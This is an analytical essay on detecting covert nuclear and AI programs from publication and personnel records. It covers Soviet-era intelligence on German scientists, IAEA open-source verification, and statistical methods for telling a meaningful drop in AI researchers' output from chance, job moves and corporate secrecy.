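Analysts worked out what the uranium was for from freight records, not from the scientists' careers. In 1946 the British learned that a ten-ton car of uranium ore was going from Czechoslovakia to Elektrostal every ten days. They also learned that Soviet authorities had ordered a German factory to produce 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. The CIA then obtained a shipping document for three carloads of calcium bound for Elektrostal. Only a large reactor would need so much metal, so the analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was at least trying to build one to make plutonium for weapons.

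The analysts were right, but they misjudged how far the work had progressed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. According to Houghton, American intelligence officers, scientists and political leaders had agreed that the earliest probable date was 1953. Lowenhaupt admits that Soviet plutonium production was much further along than the analysts had suspected. He credits the early tracking of scientists with one success, encouraging the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one.

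Western analysts probably made this error partly because they followed the Germans, whose names they knew and whose letters home they could intercept. But the Germans were not building the bomb. Kurchatov's laboratory did the successful work on graphite reactors, and analysts could not follow its staff through letters to Germany. In a general report on the Germans' contribution, the CIA later found that the Soviet side seldom showed them its own data and took very few ideas directly from them.

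Observers who follow a cohort because it is easy to follow can therefore learn little about the program, even when they track the cohort well. The number of known specialists was also a poor guide to a site's size. The CIA's *German Nuclear Scientists in the USSR* (1953) put the staff of von Ardenne's institute at about 200 in 1946, of whom only about 50 were von Ardenne's own people. German prisoners of war made up much of the rest.

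### Uranium research published as work on catalysts

In 1947 and 1948 a Moscow chemist, Dmitry Petrov, published papers on "skeleton catalysts," porous metals that speed up chemical reactions. Chemists make them by dissolving one metal out of an alloy and leaving the other. They have ordinary industrial uses, and a Western reader had no obvious reason to connect them with uranium.

Then in 1949 a scientist from Petrov's institute, whom intelligence officers nicknamed Gong, defected. In 1947 he had worked under Petrov on porous metal membranes for gaseous diffusion, in which gaseous uranium passes through tiny holes and the lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly faster. The Soviet government had promised 100,000 rubles for a membrane that worked. When analysts went back to Petrov's papers, they found that he had made his catalysts by the same method Gong described for the membranes, with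 pores of about the right size.

Petrov was still publishing, so a count of his publications would not have shown anything unusual. Even a careful reader might have taken his papers for ordinary chemistry. The evidence had been in print for up to two years, but it took someone from inside the institute to show what it meant. Petrov's papers also revealed more than the formula Peierls had published in Britain, because they described a method the secret program actually needed.

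### What the scientists revealed on their return

British and American intelligence had been preparing for the Germans' return since the late 1940s. Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, describes two linked operations. Operation Dragon identified the scientists and tried to find out when they would come home, and Dragon Return encouraged those who went to East Germany to defect. The Soviet authorities expected such efforts, so before releasing the Germans they moved them to routine work for a few years to let their knowledge go out of date.

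The last of the atomic scientists left Sukhumi for East Germany in April 1955. Hertz, von Ardenne and Volmer did not respond to Western approaches, but many of their subordinates did. Riehl defected as soon as he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize. The interviews confirmed that analysts had correctly located Born's and Pose's groups and correctly understood their fields.

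The scientists also corrected a mistake about the location of the plant that separated uranium-235. Former prisoners of war had heard of the plant only as "Kefirstadt," after the fermented milk that people drank there. Analysts had thought the most likely site was Nizhnyaya Tura in the Urals, because it had a large new power station. The scientists identified the site as Verkh-Neyvinsk, which presumably received power from Nizhnyaya Tura by transmission line.

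The most surprising finding was how little of the Germans' separation work had gone into production. At Sukhumi they had tried electromagnetic separation, gas centrifuges, thermal diffusion and a variant of Hertz's own method. Lowenhaupt reported that the Soviet program had put none of these into practice for uranium-235 and had used only a porous nickel barrier from Adolf Thiessen's group. He was wrong about centrifuges. By 1967, when he wrote, the Soviet Union was secretly using them to enrich uranium at Verkh-Neyvinsk, with a design derived partly from the Sukhumi work. The CIA had interviewed people who built the early centrifuges, so it knew who had worked on them and where, but not what happened to their work after they left.

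People still disagree about how much the Germans contributed. The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2024) describes the early Soviet test as largely the result of German expertise and espionage. In its general report, the CIA concluded that the Germans had greatly accelerated the Soviet program, although they had not worked directly on weapons. As Burr points out, that report drew only on the testimony of the returning Germans and Austrians, who knew their own contribution far better than that of Soviet colleagues they rarely saw. It therefore probably overstates their importance.

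Lowenhaupt's claim for the whole effort is more modest and easier to believe. He thought analysts needed what the Germans told them to understand later spy-plane photographs of Soviet uranium plants.

### How nuclear inspectors use scientific papers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether countries keep their nuclear material out of weapons, at first paid little attention to this kind of evidence and concentrated on inspecting the facilities that governments declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite it. The discovery of Iraq's program after the 1991 Gulf War pushed governments to strengthen inspections. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, under which countries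 declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access.

That year the IAEA also set up a center for open sources. *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) described how it worked. Software filtered thousands of items a day from news media, government agencies, universities and commercial databases, and analysts read hundreds of them. For scientific papers, the agency paid for subscription databases because ordinary search engines cover only a small part of the literature. Staff compiled more than 100 country files a year for a regular review of whether each country was keeping its commitments.

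In *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities*, El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues (2014) listed sources including the agency's nuclear literature database, Web of Science, ScienceDirect and European Patent Office data. They considered patents especially useful because inventors often file them before publishing anything. They also tested software that maps which researchers and institutions work together, within a country and across borders. Much searching is simpler, with analysts looking for relevant papers through complex word searches designed by nuclear fuel cycle experts, according to *Topic Modeling with Natural Language Processing* (Dunlavy, Bisila and colleagues, 2020).

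The analysts then compare what they find with the country's declaration. Under the Additional Protocol, a government must report some nuclear research, even if it involves no nuclear material, as well as the manufacture and trade of certain equipment and plans for new facilities. If a university team publishes an experiment on reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) and the declaration mentions no such research, the paper or the declaration may be wrong or incomplete. Inspectors can also check the paper against earlier visits, accounts of nuclear material, satellite images and environmental samples (swabs that can pick up tiny traces of uranium or plutonium).

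The IAEA's method is almost the reverse of Flerov's, because the IAEA mostly looks for published papers that do not fit what a government has declared. This gives an observer more evidence, since a paper names its authors and describes their work.

A paper alone is still seldom enough to establish whether a country is doing undeclared nuclear work. The experiment may be twenty years old when the paper appears, or the researchers may have done it abroad, simulated it on a computer or used a harmless substitute for uranium. The government may also have declared it under another name. The IAEA has to ask to find out, and often has to visit. Papers may also be fabricated or mistaken, which *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* treats as a threat to this kind of analysis.

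The IAEA is slow to declare a country free of secret nuclear work, even when it combines every source. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency was still evaluating whether another 61 had undeclared material or activities.

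### Papers that led to inspections in Egypt

Egypt is the clearest case of publications exposing undeclared nuclear work. Arms Control Today's *IAEA: Egypt's Reporting Failures 'Matter of Concern'* reports that the IAEA opened an investigation after reading documents that current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had published. The documents pointed to undeclared experiments. The agency raised them with Egyptian officials in September 2004 and then carried out several inspections.

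The suspicion was correct. By February 2005 inspectors had established that Egypt had failed to report 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, about 9 kilograms of thorium compounds and 3 kilograms of uranium metal. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists had irradiated small amounts of natural uranium in 16 experiments but extracted no plutonium. Egypt had also failed to declare a pilot plant for separation experiments, which it never completed.

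The IAEA found no indication of a weapons program, though all this could have looked like the start of one, particularly since Egypt had explored a bomb in the 1960s. The quantities were small, the work had produced little, and Egypt said it had interpreted its obligations differently from the agency. Some of the experiments could have served to make medical isotopes.

Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of IAEA safeguards, complained that the agency's later annual reports had stopped discussing Egypt, which gave the false impression that the agency had resolved the matter. Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt* described a later IAEA report. By then, Egyptian regulators had searched the country and found more undocumented items, including depleted uranium. In 2004 Egypt had told the agency that its own atomic energy authority lacked the means to control all nuclear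 work in the country. Poor record-keeping was therefore a serious alternative to deliberate concealment, and published papers could not have shown which explanation was correct.

Officials of the organization responsible for the undeclared work published the evidence themselves, which people running a tightly controlled covert program would hardly have done. Publications are more likely to expose work that a government neglected to report than work it is determined to hide.

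### A thesis on nuclear explosions in Brazil

In 2009 Dalton Barroso, a Brazilian physicist at an army research center, caused alarm by publishing research on simulating thermonuclear explosions. The research was his doctoral thesis at the Military Institute of Engineering, and part of it appeared as a book. MercoPress (2009) reported that the thesis interpreted the physics of the W-87, an American warhead.

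According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the IAEA worried that the book revealed classified design information and might be a sign of renewed Brazilian interest in nuclear weapons. The Brazilian press reported that the agency wanted Brazil to recall the book. Brazil refused to censor it, and a foreign ministry spokesman said there was no secret about the thesis.

The agency had good reason to ask. Arms Control Wonk (2014) recalls that the Brazilian military had earlier taken an interest in nuclear explosives, supposedly for peaceful uses, until civilian leaders blocked it. The involvement of an army employee and a military institute in a warhead simulation would be more likely if that interest had returned. But a physicist can study explosions without a government order or any uranium, and a country secretly designing a warhead would have a strong reason to prevent the thesis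 from being sold. No Brazilian bomb program has come to light since.

Observers in other cases took missing papers as a warning, and here they took a published paper as one. Treating both as warnings is consistent only if the observers decided beforehand what a harmless record would look like. Otherwise no record could reassure them, just as no German paper could reassure the Americans who suspected that such papers were decoys.

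### Lists of names from South Africa

Personnel evidence is much more useful when a government cooperates, as South Africa's did. The country built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them, and announced this in March 1993. According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, South Africa gave the IAEA a full history of the program and a list of the people who had worked on it, and let inspectors interview former managers and workers.

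Interviews with staff helped inspectors understand the enrichment plant's original operating records, which they also used to check what the staff had told them. From the records, they recalculated the plant's daily output over its whole life. The total was within about 25 kilograms, or roughly 5 percent, of South Africa's declared stock of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA concluded that it had no evidence of a hidden weapon or of significant missing material.

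The National Academies thought the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons without that cooperation would be through someone who knew about it and talked. A store needs few staff and little maintenance, so outsiders have almost nothing else to notice.

### Tests of whether publications can reveal a program

Case histories cannot show how often a method fails, because people mostly write about the cases that turned out to matter. A proper test would apply one method to many groups of researchers, some working on a secret program and some not, and count the programs it missed and the false positives. Researchers have tested parts of the idea, but not on weapons programs.

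The most direct attempt comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the US government. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2023) asked whether a researcher's earlier papers could show that the researcher was heading toward a particular nuclear technology. They used a civil example, the OPAL research reactor in Australia, and a 2008 paper on its cryogenic engineering. Five of the paper's nine authors had a publication history in Scopus, a large database of scientific literature.

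The team collected 29,196 records, 278 of them papers by those five authors and the rest by their co-authors. Software sorted the vocabulary of titles and abstracts into ten topics and scored each paper on every topic. Papers with similar scores fell into the same cell of a ten-dimensional grid, and the collection occupied 603 cells. The team treated an author's career as a path from cell to cell and tried to predict whether it would end in the cell that held the OPAL paper.

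To make the prediction, the team used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behavior and works out what rewards would explain it. The problem resembles guessing a driver's destination from the first few turns. The model compared four possible destinations, and after *t* moves it scored each of them as follows:

score of a destination = its probabilities added up over the *t* moves ÷ the same sum for all four destinations

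Because the formula adds probabilities, a move that almost rules out a destination lowers its score only somewhat. In the usual form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies likelihoods, the same move could nearly eliminate the destination.

For three of the five authors, the model picked the right destination after two moves. For the other two, it did so only two or three moves from the end, and one of those still had two equally likely destinations. Thomas and colleagues report this as a 60 percent success rate for early inference.

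That is weak evidence that the method works. Someone guessing at random among four destinations would get at least three out of five right about 10 percent of the time. The five authors were also not independent cases, since they wrote the target paper together. All five reached the target, so their results give no false positive rate. The reactor had started up in 2006, two years before the paper appeared, so a correct forecast of the paper was not necessarily an early warning of the reactor.

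*Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (Thomas, Weems and colleagues, 2024), a journal version of the work, describes it as a proof of concept and lists sparse data and confounding signals among the difficulties. The paper suggests using the method to decide which activities deserve further investigation, which is a reasonable aim at this stage.

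*Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023) used a larger collection to forecast how researchers' expertise would develop. Its nuclear data came from a sample of 531,000 papers published between 2015 and 2021, which a keyword filter reduced to the work of about 6,700 authors. The keywords included "plutonium" and "spent fuel," but also "electrical engineer" and "international community," so some of those authors may have had little to do with nuclear technology. A detection method that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 6,700 people would leave an agency with 67 innocent researchers to investigate.

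Trade records have so far given more concrete results. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise*, a study of nuclear smuggling that shares its title with the AI paper, applied machine learning to more than four million records and produced 50 new leads. During the two-year project, the US government added at least ten companies or other entities the team had identified to an export control list. These listings are an outside judgment that some of the leads were good, though they don't give an error rate either.

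### Which mistakes were most common

In some of the documented errors, observers were wrong about where people or plants were. In the others, they misjudged or overlooked the work's purpose, its progress or how widely a state used it.

| Mistaken or missed reading | What observers got wrong | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Pose's reactor group was east of the Urals | Place | Letters, timetables and photographs |
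| Kikoin worked at Laboratory No. 3 | Place | A telephone directory |
| The enrichment plant was probably at Nizhnyaya Tura | Place | Returning scientists |
| Volmer's work on heavy water came as a surprise | Purpose | A defector |
| Petrov's papers looked like ordinary chemistry | Purpose | A defector |
| The Soviet Union would have no bomb before 1953 | Progress | The 1949 test |
| The Soviet program made no use of centrifuges | Scale | Later disclosures |
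| Brazil might again want nuclear weapons | Purpose | No program came to light |

Mistakes about purpose, progress or scale somewhat outnumber mistakes about place, but eight cases are too few for the count to mean much. How observers corrected the mistakes is more informative. They could fix two of the three mistakes about place with more evidence of the same kind, such as another letter or a better directory, but they generally needed evidence from outside the personnel and publication record to correct the others. The mistake with the largest consequences, misjudging the date of the Soviet bomb, was about progress.

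The list probably understates how often observers lose track of people, though, because it does not count a scientist as an error if nobody noticed he was missing. Born's group left Elektrostal in 1948, and analysts did not find it again until 1951, even though they had its mail. They also knew that a mining expert named Patzschke had gone to look for uranium near Tashkent. The returning scientists reported that the search had failed, but in 1967 the CIA still did not know what had happened to him.

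## How to measure a drop in publication, and why AI researchers go quiet

Flerov found the gap in American fission research by looking through the journals in a university library. AI is much too large a field to search that way. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 12,026 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014. An observer has to use software to count the papers of certain AI researchers and find out whether they have gone quiet, and many ordinary events can make the count fall.

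### Choosing a cohort

The observer should choose which researchers to track before checking who has stopped publishing. Someone who starts from a list of those who stopped can nearly always find something they have in common, such as a former supervisor or an interest in robotics, and may mistake it for a sign of a program.

A study of falling publication should choose researchers using only what they published before the period under study. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* kept nuclear researchers with at least 20 papers in the Web of Science database between 2015 and 2021. That was reasonable for forecasting what active scientists would do next, but it would not work for finding scientists who stopped publishing, because it can exclude them. A scientist who published four papers a year from 2015 and stopped at the end of 2018 would have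 only 16 papers, too few for the list.

A researcher who averages four papers a year and happens to publish nine will probably publish fewer the next year, even without changing jobs. Choosing people for one outstanding year can therefore make an ordinary drop look significant. An average over several years is a safer baseline.

### Telling researchers with the same name apart

Many Chinese researchers have the same name once a journal prints it in the Latin alphabet, because different characters can have the same spelling. Suppose a database merges two people who each publish four papers a year into one author with eight. If one of them stops publishing, the count falls to about four. An author who averages eight papers a year will publish four or fewer about 10 percent of the time, so one person's complete silence would look like a slow year. A database can also split one person into two,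 which can make someone who is still publishing appear to have stopped.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory team that did the nuclear forecasting study also used a second collection, of machine-learning papers, and merged its duplicate researchers by hand, which left 48,500 authors. Software can also find duplicates by comparing employers and co-authors. But a covert program's recruits may change both at once, and the software would then attribute their later papers to a different person.

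### Allowing for delay

AI conferences usually take several months to review and publish a paper, and journals often take longer. If one conference rejects a paper, the authors may submit it to another and wait again. A researcher who joined a covert program in January could therefore have new papers come out for most of the year, or longer if co-authors were still finishing joint work.

Submission dates help, as they helped Jones with the German fission papers. Preprints are even better, because authors post them online before a journal or conference accepts them, sometimes within days of finishing them.

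Databases add a further delay. Counts for the most recent months always look low because new entries are still arriving, so the observer should compare the latest quarter's count with counts for earlier quarters taken equally long after they ended. The counting interval also has to suit the field. The Pacific Northwest team's machine-learning data came from three annual conferences and changed only once a year, so a monthly count would have been mostly zeros.

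### How often silence happens by chance

The simplest model of normal variation is the Poisson distribution, which applies when papers appear independently of one another at a steady average rate. If a researcher averages λ papers a year, then

probability of exactly k papers in a year = e^−λ × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For no papers at all, the formula reduces to e^−λ. A researcher who averages four papers a year is therefore silent for a whole year with probability e^−4, or about 1.8 percent. Among 5,000 such researchers, about 92 would fall silent in any given year by chance.

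The result depends heavily on the average:

| Average papers a year | Chance of a silent year | Expected silent researchers out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1,839 |
| 2 | 14% | 677 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 92 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 2 |
| 12 | 0.0006% | Almost always none |

Most researchers publish rarely, so one person's silence means little unless that person used to publish a lot. The 48,500 machine-learning authors wrote about 19,000 conference papers between 2009 and 2021. Even if each paper had four authors, they averaged fewer than two papers each in 13 years.

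The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the average exactly. If the average of four papers a year comes from 12 papers in three years, the true rate could easily be three or five. A standard Bayesian calculation that allows for this uncertainty gives a (3/4)^12, or 3.2 percent, chance of no papers in the fourth year. This raises the expected number of researchers with no papers that year from 92 to 158.

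Even if the average is right, only a fairly large program would stand out. The number of researchers who go quiet by chance varies by about ten from year to year, so 20 silent recruits would only raise the total to a level that it reaches by chance about one year in 50.

Waiting another year removes most of the silences that occur by chance. The probability of two silent years in a row is e^−8, which leaves about two of the 92. But waiting does not remove researchers who have retired or become managers, and the Poisson model does not account for them.

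### Comparing groups and testing for a change

A whole field can slow down or speed up, so the observer needs a comparison group similar in subject, career stage and employer. Suppose an institute's output falls from 200 papers to 150 while a similar institute's falls from 200 to 160. Whatever affected both institutes probably accounts for 40 of the 50 missing papers. The other ten are well within normal variation.

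Observers can detect smaller changes by counting a group's papers together. A group expected to publish 10 papers in a quarter will publish five or fewer by chance about 6.7 percent of the time. An observer who checks every quarter would therefore see at least one such quarter in about 24 percent of years. An observer watching 100 such groups would get six or seven false alarms a quarter.

If the group's output stays at half the usual level for a full year, with 20 papers instead of 40, the probability of a total that low by chance is about 1 in 2,700. This evidence is much stronger, but it takes nine months longer to collect.

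Often the observer has no particular starting date in mind. For each possible date, a change-point test calculates how much better the counts fit separate average rates before and after that date than a single rate throughout. Testing many dates makes a false break more likely, so the observer needs stronger evidence than for a date chosen in advance.

### Why one employer can silence a whole group

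All these calculations assume that each researcher goes silent independently. If 12 researchers who average four papers a year all go silent in the same year, the Poisson model gives a probability of e^−48, or about 1 in 700 billion billion. The silences almost certainly have a common cause, but it could simply be management restricting publication. If all 12 work for one company, and there is a 5 percent chance in any year that the company will stop its staff from publishing, the probability that they all go silent is about 5 percent.

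Counting employers is therefore safer than counting people. If ten unrelated companies each had that 5 percent chance, three or more would go silent in the same year only about 1 percent of the time. Real AI companies, however, have the same rivals and may tighten their rules together.

Joint papers cause a smaller version of the problem. If eight members of the cohort write a paper together and a reviewer delays it, all eight counts fall at once. Counting each paper once avoids this. Conference deadlines also make papers arrive in bunches, so the observer should estimate normal variation from the group's own history and not rely on the Poisson formula alone.

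### Traces in a record that continues

The German physicists kept publishing during the war. Petrov published a method that the Soviet uranium program needed, but presented it as research on catalysts. In such cases the number of papers barely changes, and an observer has to look at what the papers contain and who signs them.

One possible trace of a secret AI program is a subtopic missing from published research. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) describes a method that an observer could adapt to look for such a gap. Probasco and Schoeberl work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which maintains a collection of more than 259 million publications. CSET's map of science groups papers that often cite one another into nearly 87,000 clusters. Probasco and Schoeberl found the clusters with papers linked to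 the US Department of Defense, ranked them partly by recent growth compared with clusters of similar size and age, and gave AI experts a short list to discuss.

They wanted to find promising research, but an observer could reverse the search and look for clusters that keep growing after a once-active institute has stopped contributing. Their experiment did not test this use. Experts would still have to judge the results, since an institute may drop a topic because its leading specialist has left. The clear advantage of starting from an organization's own papers is that the observer doesn't have to guess the keywords, whereas a search for "uranium" would have missed Petrov's catalysts.

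Papers can also become less detailed. Coakley and colleagues used language models to check 56,800 papers for code, data and other details that help outsiders repeat the work. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024, and the share with neither fell from 29 to 4 percent. A group whose papers suddenly offered neither would now be unusual. But these figures cover only published papers, so the literature could become more open while companies withheld their most valuable results.

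Changed affiliations and broken co-author links are harder to interpret in AI than in nuclear science. If two AI researchers stop writing together, one of them may have graduated. The Pacific Northwest team tested its software on links between researchers, institutions and topics. In computational linguistics, only 29 percent of the links in the test years repeated earlier ones, compared with 45 and 63 percent in the team's two nuclear collections.

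Patent applications may also stop appearing. Patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after filing, but an American secrecy order stops publication. If an inventor who used to file every year stops appearing in the patent record, the state may have restricted the work, or the inventor may have changed jobs. Because of the normal publication delay, an observer could not notice the gap until about 18 months after it began.

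### Forecasting a researcher's next move

A forecast can serve as a more detailed baseline, because it predicts whom researchers will work with, where and on what. The Pacific Northwest team trained its software on past papers, then used it to rank 201 candidates for each future link, one correct and 200 random. The score for each ranking is 1 divided by the position of the correct candidate, so first place scores 1 and fourth place scores 0.25. Random guessing would average about 0.03.

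For AI, the software's average scores were 0.26 for predicting co-authors, 0.53 for topics and 0.73 for institutions. For nuclear research, they were 0.48, 0.22 and 0.93. If software can usually predict a researcher's institution, a surprising new affiliation may deserve a closer look. The scores would be lower in practice, though, with tens of thousands of candidates instead of 201.

*Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* includes when scientists stop publishing about a technology among the things security agencies need to know. But its tests scored only links that appeared, so they don't show how well the software would detect a disappearance. In the nuclear data, Chinese collaborations were the hardest to forecast.

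### What a count of Chinese military papers can show

*The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021), another CSET study, counted papers from 2010 to 2019 by authors who gave an affiliation with the People's Liberation Army, the police ministry or the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. These organizations' output on all subjects fell by roughly 3 percent a year in the last three years of the period. This could suggest growing secrecy, but the worldwide total in the same databases fell by just under 2 percent a year, only about one percentage point less. Scientific output worldwide was probably not shrinking. The databases may still have been missing some recent papers when the team searched them in October 2020.

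The number of AI papers by the same organizations grew by 18 percent a year. This is good evidence that China's security forces had not withdrawn from open AI research as a whole, though they could have withheld particular projects.

An observer who read only English would have missed most of this work, since 93 percent of the AI papers appeared only in CNKI, China's main academic database. The English-language papers covered nearly all the same research clusters, so the observer could have learned what the forces were studying but not how much they published.

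The papers were more useful as evidence of purpose. Rocket Force authors wrote about missile guidance and target recognition, and navy authors wrote about detecting underwater objects. Authors from the People's Armed Police wrote about hiding messages in images and detecting them. Yet 12 percent of the AI papers had authors at hospitals or other clearly medical organizations, so a military affiliation does not always mean a military project.

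Murdick and colleagues relied on the affiliations that authors gave and did not check whether anyone held two posts. They left out papers that the military paid for but its staff did not write, and they did not judge the papers' quality. A military laboratory could therefore move its most important project to a civilian university, and the count would fall only by the number of papers its own staff stopped writing.

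They also suggest that a larger share of the People's Armed Police's research may be secret, because it published fewer AI papers than the police ministry. That inference is weak without an estimate of how much research each organization does, since the force may do less. A reorganization in 2017 and 2018 could also have changed the affiliations its authors gave. The team left out the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, because it had fewer than 50 papers. With so few, there is no baseline from which to measure a drop.

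### AI companies that publish less

Commercial secrecy is the most troublesome confounder in AI because companies withhold the same research that a covert program would. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), Investing.com's summary of an April 2025 Financial Times report, Google's AI laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes more of the same report, adds that the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI and that one researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

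Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, besides protecting trade secrets, DeepMind held back work that made Google's own models look weak, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

DeepMind replied that it still shares hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind Tightens Research Release Amid AI Competition*. Both accounts can be true, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers on biology, robotics and older methods while withholding the few that matter most to its rivals.

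A fixed embargo should cause only a temporary gap. If a company starts in January to delay every paper on a subject by six months, none appears until July. After that, the usual number appears each month, describing older work. If papers are still missing two years later, the company is keeping them back for good or the research has stopped.

OpenAI's best-known example of secrecy is its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which omitted the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Companies that want to restrict outsiders are unlikely to let employees publish freely, though this doesn't measure how many papers their own researchers withhold.

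Some of the apparent decline may also be work that companies now publish elsewhere. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers had fallen by 14 percent since 2020, and suggests that large companies may increasingly use their own channels. A publication count should therefore include company reports and blog posts as well as conference papers.

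### Researchers who leave universities

Researchers who move from universities to companies publish much less, even when their new work isn't secret. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarizes a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment data. Researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote on average 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 percent more patents. By 2019, 68 percent of the AI researchers in the data worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001.

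A 65 percent fall would cut an average of four papers a year to 1.4. Under a Poisson model, the chance of publishing nothing in a year would then rise from 1.8 percent to about 25 percent. If one in 20 members of a 5,000-person cohort made such a move, the expected number of researchers with no papers that year would rise from 92 to about 149. The real number would probably be higher, because some people who move stop publishing altogether while others hardly slow down.

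If a researcher stops publishing papers and starts to appear on a company's patents, commercial work is the obvious explanation. The absence of patents is less informative, because the chance that a researcher patented anything in a year rose by only 6 percentage points after a move. The large average increase in patents must therefore come from relatively few people.

Success at conferences makes researchers more likely to go quiet later. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company over the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. They estimate that these moves reduce the total number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. An observer who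 builds a cohort from recent conference papers will therefore include many people who are about to publish less.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry. A covert program would probably want the same people. After they move, their papers tend to be less novel and less influential, so a decline in quality also has an ordinary explanation.

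Miserocchi and colleagues' data on moves end in 2020, before the launch of ChatGPT and the controls reported at DeepMind. Researchers who have joined AI companies since then may publish even less.

### Chinese laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Chinese AI companies gave outsiders more to observe during this period than some American ones. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a more closed Chinese system since January 2025, when DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model with open weights. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are public.) But DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot were still releasing open-weight models in August 2026.

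That month, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that Alibaba would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model so far. In September, *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) described Chinese companies pressing ahead with open-source tools while American executives warned that AI development might need to slow down.

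Model releases differ from papers because a company can publish weights without explaining how it trained the model or naming the people who did the work. If it does publish a list of contributors, an observer can compare it with the list for the previous model. This comparison is one of the few ways to follow a cohort inside a company, though people also drop off such lists when they change teams.

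A sudden silence at one of these Chinese companies would be more surprising than the same silence at OpenAI, because the company would be abandoning an established habit. It still might not mean a covert program. Webster notes that Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control in July 2026, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them. If Beijing restricted open models to prevent criminal misuse, many companies could stop releasing them at about the same time.

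### AI tools and rising output

The normal level of publication is also rising, partly because AI makes papers easier to write. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026) cites a *Nature* study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences, which found that scientists who adopted AI tools published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. Some of the difference may be because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The study, an earlier version of which is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), also found that AI use narrowed the range of topics studied. If that is happening in AI research too, researchers will leave some subtopics for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

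A group whose output stays flat while everyone else publishes more may have lost people. Suppose a researcher who used to write four papers a year can write 12 with AI tools, but now spends two-thirds of the time on a secret project. The researcher still publishes four a year, so a comparison with past output shows no change. Only a comparison with similar researchers, who now publish 12, would reveal the drop.

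Complete silence becomes harder to explain by chance. At an average of 12 papers a year, the Poisson probability of a silent year is about six in a million. But a covert program could use the same tools to produce harmless papers under its recruits' names. This would take little effort, less than the decoys that American scientists suspected in Germany.

### Silence that would still be informative

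If a group of generative AI researchers at one American company stops publishing, that is little evidence of a secret or military program. The company has commercial reasons to keep their work private and has probably restricted publication already.

It would be more telling if eight specialists in training large models, at five Chinese universities, stopped publishing within a few months of one another while their colleagues in the same departments carried on. Five universities are unlikely to adopt the same publication ban by chance. Academics also need to keep publishing to win grants and promotions, and their students may need papers to graduate. If the students switched to other supervisors at the same time, the professors had probably left their normal work, even if their universities' websites still listed them.

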